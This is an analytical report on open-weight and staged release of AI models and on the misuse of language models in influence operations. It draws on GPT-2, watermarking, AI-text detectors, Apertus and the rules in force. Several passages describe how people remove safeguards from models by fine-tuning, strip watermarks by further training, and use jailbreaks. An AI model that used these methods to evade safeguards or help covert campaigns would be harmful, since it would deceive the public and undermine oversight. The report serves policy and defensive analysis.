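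Existing programmes often leave these details vague. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined the public terms of ten programmes that give academics access to advanced AI. Six did not state how long access lasted, and seven reported no measure of use or results. In eight or nine, the terms did not clearly allow award winners to use the model without a university's approval. Lavinda also traced the process at one American university. The counts come only from public documents, so they can't show how much work the gaps prevented. Still, developers can't answer the objection by pointing to a programme that researchers struggle to use.

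### Copies that nobody can recall

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Outsiders found that it now flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from the same company with more than 3 million downloads a month. If someone discovered a comparable fault in that model, OpenAI could not withdraw the copies people had already downloaded.

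Developers also can't rely on safeguards to keep working in copies of an openly released model. A user can switch off any filter that runs alongside the model, and further training can undo refusals built into the weights. Casper and colleagues report that people have altered thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

Some open-weight developers acknowledge that releasing weights carries extra risk. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* for Concordia AI, a research group, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its own models' weights. They point out that one skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and republish it for people with no skill. They therefore recommend judging an open model by what a capable user could turn it into, and treating it as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted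 one. They still consider the benefits of openness substantial, including research and local control of data.

The argument from irreversibility is strongest when the developer knows little about the danger, because it can publish a hosted model after finding it harmless but can't take back a published one if it proves harmful. But the defensive work that outsiders would have done while the developer waits is also lost for good. The argument is weaker for an ordinary text generator when people can already download several equally good ones.

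Restriction can also fail in a single step. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for them. By early March someone had posted them publicly online. Like the leak of Stable Diffusion, this is strong evidence against relying on vetted downloads, but weaker evidence against hosting, which gives users no file to pass on. Hosted models can still leak. Commey counts theft, leaks and copying a model through its answers among the routes to a substitute, and each additional route shortens the expected wait for one.

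### Labels on machine-written text

A host can also mark what its model writes. In a common method, software uses a secret key to choose a new list of words to favour at each step. Suppose each list contains a quarter of the vocabulary. A 200-word text by a human should contain about 50 favoured words. If a text contains 90, chance is a very unlikely explanation, and anyone with the key can conclude that the model probably wrote it.

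With open weights, users run the model themselves and can skip the step that adds the watermark. Developers have therefore tried to build the watermark into the weights. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, tested such watermarks with a detector set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of unmarked text. The detector caught about 98 per cent of marked text at first. After they trained the model further on a subject such as mathematics, without trying to remove the watermark, the detector caught only 15 to 25 per cent of text on that subject and 28 to 40 per cent of other text.

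Newer watermarks last longer. Scharff and colleagues developed one that better survives merging, in which users combine several models into one. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) introduces another that is harder to remove by further training than earlier ones. But this method requires the developer to keep the unmarked original private, so it can't be added to models whose original weights are already public. A campaign could use one of those models instead.

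Tse and colleagues conclude that open release fundamentally undermines reliable labelling. This gives hosted models an advantage, but so far hosts have made limited use of it. Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watermarking*, knew of only three companies using invisible watermarks as of September 2025: Google, Meta and Amazon. OpenAI had developed one for text but decided against using it, citing concerns that included false accusations, stigma for people writing in a second language, and how easily users could remove the watermark. Legal pressure has since grown in the European Union. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) gave 2 August 2026 as the start of new labelling duties.

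Even a well-kept mark would be a weak defence against the short comments that many campaigns post. Suppose a 20-word comment contains nine favoured words, the same proportion as in the longer text. A human writer would use nine or more by chance about 4 per cent of the time, so a platform checking a million genuine comments would wrongly flag around 40,000. A mark also can't show who is behind a post or why they wrote it. It offers no protection against misuse of an audience simulator either, because the campaign doesn't publish the simulator's forecasts.

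## The case for graded release, and the rules now in force

Some people argue that access to a model should depend on its assessed risk, rather than on a single choice between publishing and withholding. Under graded release, a developer would publish most models freely, open riskier ones in stages or to vetted users first, and keep a few private. Several developers already make release decisions this way because they fear biological weapons and cyberattacks. Graded release is harder to apply to influence operations because developers have no agreed way to measure how much a model would help a covert campaign, and the abilities useful to one are mostly ordinary, such as writing fluently.

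### From a list of options to a set of tiers

A few months after OpenAI first held back GPT-2, *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) argued that the debate was becoming polarised because people treated release as a yes-or-no decision. A developer also chooses what to release, when and to whom. It can publish a running program, the weights, the code or only a description of the idea. It can publish at once, after a fixed delay, or after an outside event, such as another team replicating the work. It can admit anyone, approve applicants one by one, or audit people once and then give them access to everything at a certain "safety level", a term borrowed from laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. Ovadya and Whittlestone listed these options without recommending a particular combination.

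They cared about timing because of what they called the access ratchet. Before a capability does lasting harm, attackers have to learn of it, turn it into a working tool and find it worth using, and each step is hard to undo. Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's expression in live video, had existed for three years. Its makers had kept the code private, and nobody had yet built an easy-to-use product from it. Realistic fake faces, by contrast, took technical skill to generate for more than a year, but then websites offered them to everyone, and they fitted straight into the existing business of creating fake accounts. These two examples show that a published idea and a usable tool are separate dangers, though they can't show that withholding code caused the different outcomes.

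Ovadya and Whittlestone's options for graded release also cover how much detail to publish about possible misuse. They included this because describing a harmful use can alert attackers who had not thought of it, but platforms may not build defences until the public is worried.

In 2021 the Partnership on AI, an association of companies, universities and charities, called for considering harms earlier in the research process. It recommended that researchers discuss foreseeable harms in their papers, that research leaders review those harms while a project is under way, and that conferences consider them in peer review. These recommendations cover general research practice and don't give a team a rule for deciding who should get a particular model.

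Özcan and colleagues proposed tiers for open-weight models. Most would remain free to download. If a model exceeded an agreed safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only verified researchers could download it, much as UK Biobank shares its medical data only with approved users. Other people could use it in a sandbox, where they could experiment without holding the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models might not be safe in any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to those models. They want government AI safety institutes to lead in setting the thresholds.

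Tse and colleagues come closer to a decision rule by sorting models into three zones. A developer can release a green-zone model openly right away, provided that the risk stays acceptable even if others alter the model for harmful purposes. The developer should release a yellow-zone model only in stages, to vetted users or through hosting, and should suspend the release of a red-zone model. Large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation are among the dangers that can put a model in the red zone.

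The zone depends on where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society can absorb the harm. Tse and colleagues ask for an overall judgement and give no formula. For influence operations, society's ability to absorb harm is hard to judge because it varies by country. A country with a strong press and well-staffed platforms may cope with a model that would do real damage elsewhere, but published weights reach both countries at once. A developer would have to judge the release by the less resilient country, or accept that people there will bear more of the risk.

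Z.AI, which co-wrote this framework, released its GLM-5.3 model in stages in August 2026. Vetted security partners tested it first. The company then widened access and opened an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This shows that a commercial developer of open models can delay releasing weights until it has finished safety testing. It is weaker evidence about influence operations, because security specialists are better placed to find hacking risks than to judge whether a model would help someone impersonate voters.

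### Describing the attacker before the test

Any assessment of misuse assumes something about the person misusing the model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) surveyed the safety policies of twelve developers as of April 2026 and found that these assumptions were often vague or missing. One company, Magic, described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others referred to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining the terms, and several described no attacker. The companies with the fullest descriptions mostly kept their models closed, although developers of open models need such descriptions more because they can't correct a mistaken release.

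Zhang proposes that developers specify six attributes of the attacker before testing, just as medical researchers register a trial's methods before seeing its results. The proposal deals with weapons and cyberattacks, but the attributes also suit influence operations. The table applies them to an invented firm that sells covert campaigns.

| Attribute | The invented firm | What this changes in the test |
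|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Can run a downloaded model and find an altered version | Testers examine altered copies as well as the original |
| Prior domain knowledge | Has run campaigns before and employs a native speaker | The native speaker corrects the text before anyone tries to detect it |
| Organisational capacity | Ten staff | Testers compare the output with what ten people could write unaided |
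| Operational infrastructure | Already controls some accounts | Testers judge posts in the setting where readers would see them |
| Financial capacity | A modest budget | Testers leave out models too expensive for the firm to run |
| Time horizon | Six weeks before a vote | The firm may revise its messages during the test |

The same model could get a different grade with a different attacker profile. A state agency with hundreds of fluent writers might gain little from a model that would transform this firm's business. Specifying the profile lets outsiders see which attacker the developer had in mind, though it doesn't settle which attacker matters most.

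### Stanford's simulated people

A Stanford team led by Joon Sung Park had to decide how much access to allow to its audience simulator. The team recruited more than a thousand Americans and had an AI interviewer question each one about their life and opinions. The interviews lasted two hours, according to *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). The team then gave each transcript to a language model to create a simulated copy of that person.

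People don't always answer the same question the same way twice, so the team adjusted its accuracy measure to allow for this. Participants took the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, twice, two weeks apart. If a woman gives the same answer to 80 of 100 questions both times, and her simulated copy matches 68 of her original answers, the copy scores 68 divided by 80, or 85 per cent. Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* reports an average score of 85 per cent. On personality tests, the copies' scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the participants' own. In economic games, where people decide how to share or risk money, the correlation was 0.66.

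The score is relative, so it makes the copies sound more accurate than they are. In the invented example, the copy still gets 32 answers in 100 wrong. The survey also measures opinions that people already hold, whereas a campaign wants to know how they will react to something new. The team came closer to testing this by running the copies through five published social science experiments, in which different groups received different treatments. The copies reproduced four of the five results, and so did the human participants.

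The access plan has two levels. Researchers can see aggregated responses to fixed tasks, such as the share of simulated copies choosing each answer to a survey question. Researchers who pass a review can give the copies open tasks and see individual responses. Stanford HAI reports that applicants must give strict assurances and that the team did not release the copies for public use. Park compared a simulated copy to genetic data and said the person it portrays should control it.

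The plan was mainly meant to protect the participants' privacy, but it also makes sense as a safeguard against influence operations. Someone with first-level access learns roughly what an ordinary opinion poll would reveal. They can't write a rumour and ask which people would believe it, because that is an open task. A vetted researcher could ask and get answers, but wouldn't necessarily get the interviews behind them, which reduces the danger of a leak like LLaMA's.

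The barrier protects these interviews but not the published method. A campaign with enough money could interview its own thousand people, and an AI interviewer would make that cheaper. The campaign would still have to find willing participants. The interviews do seem to matter, since copies built only from demographic facts, or from a short paragraph that each participant wrote, were less accurate. Restricting the data therefore helps, mostly against operators who can't gather their own.

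### Apertus and less common languages

The Swiss AI Initiative made the opposite decision in 2025 with Apertus, a family of language models. It published the weights of both models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, along with the training code and the means to reconstruct the training data. It wanted the models to work well in languages that other developers neglect. The larger model translated between German and the varieties of Romansh, a Swiss minority language, better than Llama 3.3 70B, an open model of the same size.

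The same strength created a risk, because covert campaigns in small languages have usually needed people who write those languages well, and a model that writes good Romansh might remove that need. The developers considered a "moderately sophisticated malicious user" who generates disinformation in a language that Apertus handles better than existing tools do. They wanted to prevent such misuse without taking the model away from people who speak the language.

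The developers tested by hand whether the model's output could be recognised as machine-written. Common detectors consistently flagged it in the languages tested, even when the prompts were elaborate, and did not flag text written by people. In the least-resourced languages and dialects, the output contained enough oddities for readers to recognise it without a detector. The developers judged the risk sufficiently mitigated, and found nothing in this or their other manual tests that would justify delaying the release.

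Both findings might not hold against a different attacker. If the firm in the table employs one native speaker to correct the oddities, readers lose their main clue and detectors may lose theirs. It is unclear from the phrase "moderately sophisticated" whether the developers meant to exclude such a firm. They also reported no detection rates for this test, and they relied on prompting, whereas an attacker with the weights could train the model further on good writing in the target language. Social media companies may also have little reason to run a detector for a language with a few tens of thousands of speakers.

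The developers said they did not count on refusals as a safeguard in an open model. They considered resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into complying) the responsibility of whoever runs the model. On a standard benchmark of harmful requests, the larger model gave harmful answers to about 10 per cent of direct requests and 36 per cent of those that used known jailbreaks.

Testing an altered copy would have been unusual. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing deliberately harmful fine-tuning before release. The Apertus assessment is still notable because it names a particular kind of influence operation and explains why the developers thought the risk acceptable. It supports the modest conclusion that unedited output was easy to spot in 2025. Whether that justified open release depends on how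 much speakers of these languages gained, and the developers had good reason to expect a large gain.

### What companies have promised on manipulation

Most large developers have published safety policies that require extra safeguards or block a release once a model reaches a certain level of capability. Zhang notes that nearly all of these policies set such thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks. Two of the largest companies changed their policies on manipulation in opposite directions during 2025, and Zhang's survey still listed those versions as current in April 2026.

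OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, treated persuasion as one of four tracked risks. A model still rated "high" after safeguards could not be deployed. The second version, from April 2025, dropped persuasion from the list and covered only risks that were, among other things, severe, measurable, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion by prohibiting the use of its products for political manipulation and by investigating misuse, including influence operations.

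That choice is defensible for a hosted model but poorly suited to open weights. In August 2025, less than four months after dropping persuasion, OpenAI published the open-weight gpt-oss models. Tse and colleagues cite OpenAI's pre-release tests of altered versions, which covered biological and cyber misuse. So for influence operations, the company had replaced a check before release with checks that work only on models it hosts.

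In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a harmful manipulation threshold for models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale. The threshold covers the subject that OpenAI removed, but few known influence operations come near it. A model can be of real help to a contractor who uses it to translate comments and vary their wording, with abilities that would never reach the threshold. The threshold may serve to flag unusually persuasive models while leaving everyday misuse to other controls.

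Neither promise binds competitors. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release openly, and that there is no common standard for deciding which company is right.

### The law in Europe

The European Union's AI Act, together with a code of practice that helps developers comply with it, comes closest to a graded scheme. The act separates models by risk and presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of such models must assess and reduce that risk. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

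A developer that publishes a model's weights under a free and open licence, with information about the model's design and use, is exempt from some duties to supply technical documentation. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, so the largest open models face the same risk assessment as closed ones.

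Apertus shows where the line falls. A common estimate of training computation multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens, or pieces of text, and then by six. For the larger model that gives

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴

which is below the threshold. Unless the Commission designated the model separately, the law did not require its developers to study disinformation as a systemic risk. They did so by choice. Computation is a reasonable guide to whether a model might help with the hardest scientific tasks, but a poor one for influence operations, since much smaller models can write convincing comments.

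For models above the threshold, the code of practice addresses influence operations fairly directly by making harmful manipulation one of four risks that signatories must always assess. The others are certain weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The definition of harmful manipulation covers attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations through persuasion, deception or personal targeting, especially where people can't detect the influence. OpenAI signed the code, so it has to assess manipulation for its largest models in Europe even though its own framework no longer tracks persuasion. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the act.

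Özcan and colleagues explain that, for open models, the code emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation and telling later users about the risks. If a model passes its assessment, following the code is close to publishing the model with a warning.

A separate part of the act bans AI systems that use deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. The ban applies to those who supply or use such a system, so it could cover the organiser of an influence campaign. It gives developers of general models little guidance on whether to publish the weights, and it would be difficult to enforce against an operator hiding abroad.

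### The United States and China

American policy has moved away from graded release. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, took a graded position in its report to President Biden on open weights. It concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting them, but advised the government to keep collecting evidence and be ready to act.

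In January 2025 President Trump rescinded the executive order that had commissioned the report and required developers of advanced models to share safety information. His administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, encouraged open-weight models and called for the government's standards agency to remove references to misinformation from its voluntary guidelines on AI risk. The NTIA's advice depended on officials watching for harm, but the plan discouraged them from watching for influence operations.

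As of December 2026, no federal law requires developers to assess, before publishing a model, whether it would help a covert influence campaign. California requires developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Under the law, these include mass-casualty weapons, serious crimes committed by AI without human oversight, and models escaping their developers' control. An influence campaign that swung an election would not normally count as a catastrophic risk.

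Chinese rules matter because Chinese developers publish many of the best open models. Özcan and colleagues describe regulations from 2023 that apply to both open and closed models but deal mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights. China's cybersecurity standards committee has gone further on openness. According to Tse and colleagues, it wants developers and open-source communities to tell users about the risks of downloaded models and to specify forbidden uses. Like much of the European code's advice on open models, this is a disclosure rule and does not limit who can download the weights.

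### Copies, vetting and altered models

Critics of graded release object that its restrictions last only until someone copies the weights. This is true of any grade that lets users download them, including the vetted tier proposed by Özcan and colleagues. A hosted stage is less vulnerable because users can't download the weights. Casper and colleagues recommend hosted stages because developers can watch for unexpected uses and improve their safeguards while they still control the model. What developers learn can still be useful after they release the weights.

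The influence operators that developers most need to learn about may not take part in the early stages of a graded release, because an operator who knows that the weights will appear in three months can wait. The delay then helps only if defenders use the time, and social habits change more slowly than software. Nobody has defined the event that would show society was ready for the next stage.

Researchers have looked for ways to release most of a model without giving anyone a complete copy. In split deployment, users run part of the model and the developer keeps the rest on its own servers. Casper and colleagues report that split deployment is slow, because the two parts must communicate at every step, and that attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part. They present it as a possible intermediate stage, but say that researchers don't yet understand its security well.

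Grading releases one at a time can also hide a gradual rise in risk. Suppose each new open model is 5 per cent more useful to a campaign than the last, and reviewers consider a 5 per cent increase acceptable. Ten releases in a row would pass, but the tenth model would be about 63 per cent more useful than the model that preceded the first. For this reason, Tse and colleagues recommend periodic reviews of the cumulative trend.

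Another weakness of vetting is that reviewers most easily trust people from institutions they already know. Ovadya and Whittlestone noted that in 2019, researchers who received requests for a risky model often checked applicants by searching for them on Google. Such a search favors applicants from a well-known university over a two-person newsroom investigating a local campaign. A respected employer also proves little about an applicant's intentions, since a contractor for a government influence operation could hold a university post.

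Ovadya and Whittlestone suggested shared vetting systems and release standards, perhaps run by outside bodies, so that a few research groups would not control access. A small newsroom would then not have to persuade each developer separately, but it would still have to persuade the vetters. The Stanford plan offers a partial alternative by grading the task as well as the applicant. Anyone doing general research gets the safer function, and only the riskier one requires a review. This works where a developer can separate the two functions, as with fixed surveys and open questions. Separating them is much harder with a general text generator, because a request for ten comments about a river law might come from a campaigner, a teacher or a novelist.

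The remaining objection is that users can remove the safeguards from open weights. Casper and colleagues accept that developers can make this harder but cannot prevent it. They see more promise in leaving dangerous material out of the training data, since a model can't easily gain that knowledge later. The evidence so far suggests that this works for whole fields of science or engineering, but not for simpler tendencies such as producing toxic text or complying with harmful requests.

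Influence operations rely on skills that a developer can't remove without making the model less useful. A developer can train a useful model that knows little about dangerous viruses, but a model that can write a sympathetic letter can also write a deceptive one. Ovadya and Whittlestone called this the conflation problem, since the ability to hold a convincing conversation is equally useful for support and manipulation. The grades between full release and no release therefore have to rely on hosting when the model generates content. The makers of an audience simulator built on private interviews have more options, because they can publish the method and code while withholding the interviews that make it accurate.

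## What holding back GPT-2 achieved in 2019

GPT-2 was an early trial of staged release for a text generator, and OpenAI published a good deal about how it went. In February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced a model with 1.5 billion parameters that could continue a passage coherently for a page or more. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce spam or fake social media posts, so it withheld the weights, training code and training data and published only a much smaller version.

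GPT-2 was a crude tool by today's standards. It sometimes described fires burning under water, and even on familiar subjects it produced reasonable text only about half the time. OpenAI admitted that some researchers could build their own copy. The company hoped that holding back the weights would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss what to publish.

### Four releases in nine months

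In February, OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May, it announced a staged release, which MIT Technology Review described as a revision of the company's stance. The stages therefore did not follow a plan fixed in advance.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for producing text |
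| May | 355 million | Sample output from all four sizes and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A first report and a template for sharing models with researchers |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and an updated report |

When OpenAI decided on the May release, it considered how easily people could get coherent text from each model size, how soon others might publish a similar model, how much demand there was for beneficial uses, and whether anyone was misusing the versions already available.

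*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains how OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2. It divides possible attackers into unskilled people, programmers who could build something like a spam tool, and highly skilled groups such as state agencies. The first two groups are easier to observe, so OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. It found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, which it attributed to press coverage, and this discussion had declined by mid-May. The people involved seemed to know little about machine learning, and OpenAI found no clear cases of anyone sharing malicious code.

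OpenAI's search for misuse was weakest where Solaiman and colleagues expected the most serious cases. They thought that the most skilled groups, such as state agencies, were the most likely to have both the means and the motive to misuse GPT-2, but said that OpenAI could not devote significant resources to them. They also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

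### How convincing the text was

OpenAI gave four outside research organisations early access to the larger models. These partners were not fully independent, because OpenAI's standard agreement required them to submit papers to it 30 days before sending them to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of Politiwatch tested whether readers found GPT-2's news stories credible. They gave different sizes of the model the opening of a New York Times article about the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and chose the best continuations by hand. About 66 per cent of readers found the 355-million-parameter model's stories credible. The figure was around 75 per cent for the two larger models, statistically similar to the result for the real article.

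Choosing stories by hand reasonably imitated what a human propagandist would do, but it hid the models' failures. According to the appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), one rejected story switched from North Korea to a long passage about Easter cake. So Kreps and McCain ran a second study without hand-picking. Software removed stray material such as advertisements from 300 stories per model, and 200 people per model each read one story. They rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, each from 1 to 4, and the researchers converted the total to a 1-to-10 scale. The average scores were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model.

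The difference in average score between the two largest models was not statistically significant, and OpenAI said this made it more inclined to release the full version. That reasoning compares the full model only with one OpenAI had already published. The averages also don't show differences at the top of the range, which matter to an operator who can discard bad stories. The full model's story received a perfect score from 19 of the 200 readers, against 14 for the next size down, though this gap is small and could be due to chance.

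Many readers noticed errors and explained them away. Several suspected fake news, but none said they thought a machine had written the story. But a credible story does not necessarily change minds. In their full set of experiments, published in 2020, Kreps, McCain and Brundage reported that reading the generated text did little to change people's views on policy. This is a reason to doubt that GPT-2 was very dangerous, although reading one story once is much weaker exposure than a long campaign.

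### Extremist text and the detector

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies tested whether extremists could adapt GPT-2. They further trained four copies, one each on white supremacist, jihadist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist writing. Each copy soon picked up the vocabulary of its sources, and software that sorted the output by topic could largely separate the four ideologies. The copies were still inconsistent at times. The white supremacist one produced a passage attacking Christianity, apparently because a manifesto in its training data included such arguments in order to rebut them. The researchers measured vocabulary and topics, so their results don't show that the text would have recruited anyone.

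They also ran the adapted models' output through an existing detector, which missed most of it but almost never flagged human writing. Even a detector this weak can be useful against a network of accounts. If a network posts 500 machine-written texts and the detector catches 2 per cent of them, it produces ten flags. If the detector wrongly flags one human text in 10,000, 500 genuine posts would produce a flag only about one time in 20, so ten flags would be strong grounds for suspicion.

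OpenAI's own detector did much better, with about 95 per cent accuracy on the full model's output. It was built on RoBERTa, a language model designed to analyse text rather than write it. Accuracy was lower on short passages, passing 90 per cent only at around 70 words. Accuracy also depended on how the generating software chose each word from the likely candidates. Some detectors trained on one method did no better than chance on another, although training on a more varied method mostly solved this.

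Even 95 per cent accuracy is too low for a platform to remove posts automatically. Suppose 10,000 of a million posts are machine-written, and the detector correctly classifies 95 per cent of each kind. It catches 9,500 machine-written posts but also flags 49,500 human ones, so about five in six flags are wrong. OpenAI estimated in August that a working system might need accuracy of 99.9 to 99.99 per cent. It recommended combining detectors with human judgement and account data, such as when accounts post and whom they connect with.

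### The copy that two students built

*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), posted on fast.ai the day after the February announcement, estimated that training a copy in a month would cost about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but none had published a full-size model.

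Later that month, two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2. According to Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues in *OpenGPT-2*, the two had no previous experience with language models. They adapted the published code of Grover, the fake-news generator, collected their own version of the training data, and matched GPT-2's performance fairly closely on most of the tests they ran. They estimated that the cloud computing cost about $50,000, and thanked Google for providing the computers.

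By August 2019, anyone could download a model similar to the one OpenAI was withholding, so the delay lasted about six months for the public rather than nine. The last stage of OpenAI's delay, from August to November, kept very little from people.

Gokaslan and colleagues argued that publishing the model added little danger because so many people could replicate it. But a small group of trolls without $50,000 or a sponsor had no access until somebody published a copy. The students' replication shows that OpenAI could not have withheld this level of capability for long, since a single team willing to publish could make it available to everyone.

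Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish his own copy of GPT-2 but changed his mind after talking to other researchers, and the company Hugging Face kept some of its models private. But coordination was patchy. OpenAI could rarely find out how far other teams had got, and the Brown group tried several times to contact GPT-2's authors for technical details but failed.

According to an estimate quoted on a software blog (Willison, 2026), training a model that outscores GPT-2 now costs about $73, compared with $43,000 in 2019.

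### Whether a generator is its own best detector

Gokaslan and colleagues also defended publication by arguing that defenders needed the model. They took this argument from *Defending Against Neural Fake News* by Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), who developed the text generator Grover. Readers rated propaganda as slightly more trustworthy after Grover rewrote it, at 2.42 out of 3 against 2.19 for the human version. Zellers and colleagues then trained Grover as a detector on 5,000 of its own articles and 5,000 real ones. It told Grover's articles from real news with 92 per cent accuracy, while the best alternative reached 73 per cent. They concluded that keeping generators private would leave the public with little defence.

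They had a plausible explanation. At each step, Grover's software discards the least likely words and picks from the rest. Suppose it keeps words that make up 96 per cent of the total probability. If people choose words roughly as the model predicts, the chance that a human writer never uses a discarded word in 200 words is

0.96²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0003

or about three in 10,000. A long article with no unlikely words therefore looks suspicious. The model that produced it gives the most exact estimate of which words the software discarded, whereas a different model would draw the line elsewhere.

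Much of Grover's lead came from its size, though. The detector that scored 92 per cent had 1.5 billion parameters. At 355 million parameters, Grover scored 79.5 per cent against the largest generator, and a detector built on GPT-2 scored 70.1. The smallest Grover scored only 71.3. If the argument was right, publishing a small version of a model would not have helped defenders much against the large one.

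Zellers and colleagues were more cautious in practice than in their argument. They first gave only researchers access to the largest Grover model, then released it to everyone some months later, when other large models were already public and they expected little harm. In *Why We Released Grover* (2019), Zellers suggested that reviewers might vote on whether to publish a potentially dangerous model.

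OpenAI's detector soon cast doubt on the argument. RoBERTa, which has a different design from GPT-2, detected GPT-2's output better than a GPT-2 model of the same size did. OpenAI needed a large supply of GPT-2's text for training, and a developer can publish text without publishing weights. OpenAI had done this in May, when it released about 250,000 samples for each model and setting.

Later work also tested detectors that were different models from the generator. *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues, 2023) measured the chance that a model would rank a machine-written text as more machine-like than a human-written one. On text from ChatGPT, a model with 125 million parameters scored 0.81, while one with 6 billion scored 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. Whether the detector resembled the generator made little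 difference.

The most capable models have since become good detectors too. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a written instruction and tested them on more than 36,000 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97 per cent of fully machine-written texts, the same share as Pangram 4.1, a specialised detector. It wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human documents, and Pangram flagged none. Desai and colleagues found little sign that models favoured their own writing or were especially good at catching it.

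Zellers and colleagues were right that strong language models can make strong detectors, but their conclusion about publication has not held. On a smaller set of documents, six hosted models averaged 93 to 94 per cent accuracy at identifying who wrote the prose, while the best open-weight model tested reached 83 per cent. Defenders can use these hosted models without anyone publishing the weights. But the documents averaged about 750 words, so the results are weaker evidence about the short comments that many campaigns post.

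A weaker version of the argument still holds, because detectors trained on one set of generators often do worse on others. In *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026), accuracy reached 99.5 per cent on familiar material, but the best system reached only 85.9 per cent on a collection covering many subjects and generators. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) reports a similar drop. Defenders therefore benefit from fresh output from each new model, which they can get through hosted access or published samples. Open weights also let them study versions that someone has trained further, like Middlebury's, which is a real but much narrower advantage.

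### Three explanations for the lack of misuse

When OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Three explanations fit that evidence: the delay may have kept the model from people who would have misused it, GPT-2 may have been of little use to them, or people may have misused it where OpenAI wasn't looking.

How much the lack of detected misuse shows depends on how likely OpenAI's monitoring was to detect it. Suppose there was an even chance that some covert group used GPT-2 in 2019. If the monitoring had a 90 per cent chance of catching such a group, finding nothing lowers the probability that one existed from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent. If it had a 10 per cent chance, the probability falls only to about 47 per cent. OpenAI's own account of its monitoring suggests that its chance of catching a state agency was closer to 10 per cent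 than to 90.

Kreps and McCain later wrote that OpenAI had delayed the full model to monitor use and put safeguards in place. The delay did produce a detector, the partner studies and a model-sharing agreement. But OpenAI could monitor use of only the smaller versions, because outsiders did not yet have the full one. OpenAI also hoped the delay would give the public time to become more sceptical of what it read, but it reported no measurement of whether this happened.

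To distinguish between the explanations, researchers could have both compared the amount of misuse found before and after the weights became public and tested the monitoring. For the test, they could have run harmless accounts that posted machine-written text, with a platform's permission, and counted how many the monitors found.

| Explanation | Misuse found after publication | Test accounts found |
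|---|---|---|
| The delay worked | Rises | Most |
| GPT-2 was of little use to operators | Stays low | Most |
| The monitoring missed the misuse | Stays low | Few |

The before-and-after count would still need a comparison group, because other models were improving at the same time. Salesforce, for example, released CTRL that year, a text generator that was easier to steer than GPT-2. If operators had quickly adopted CTRL but had not used the smaller versions of GPT-2, this would have suggested that withholding a capable model kept something useful from them.

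The students' copy unintentionally allowed part of this comparison, because from late August anyone could download a model much like the full GPT-2. More than two months later, OpenAI still had no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI's delay is a poor explanation for that lack of evidence, which makes the other two explanations more likely. But two months is a short time for an operator to hear about a model, learn to run it and build it into a campaign.

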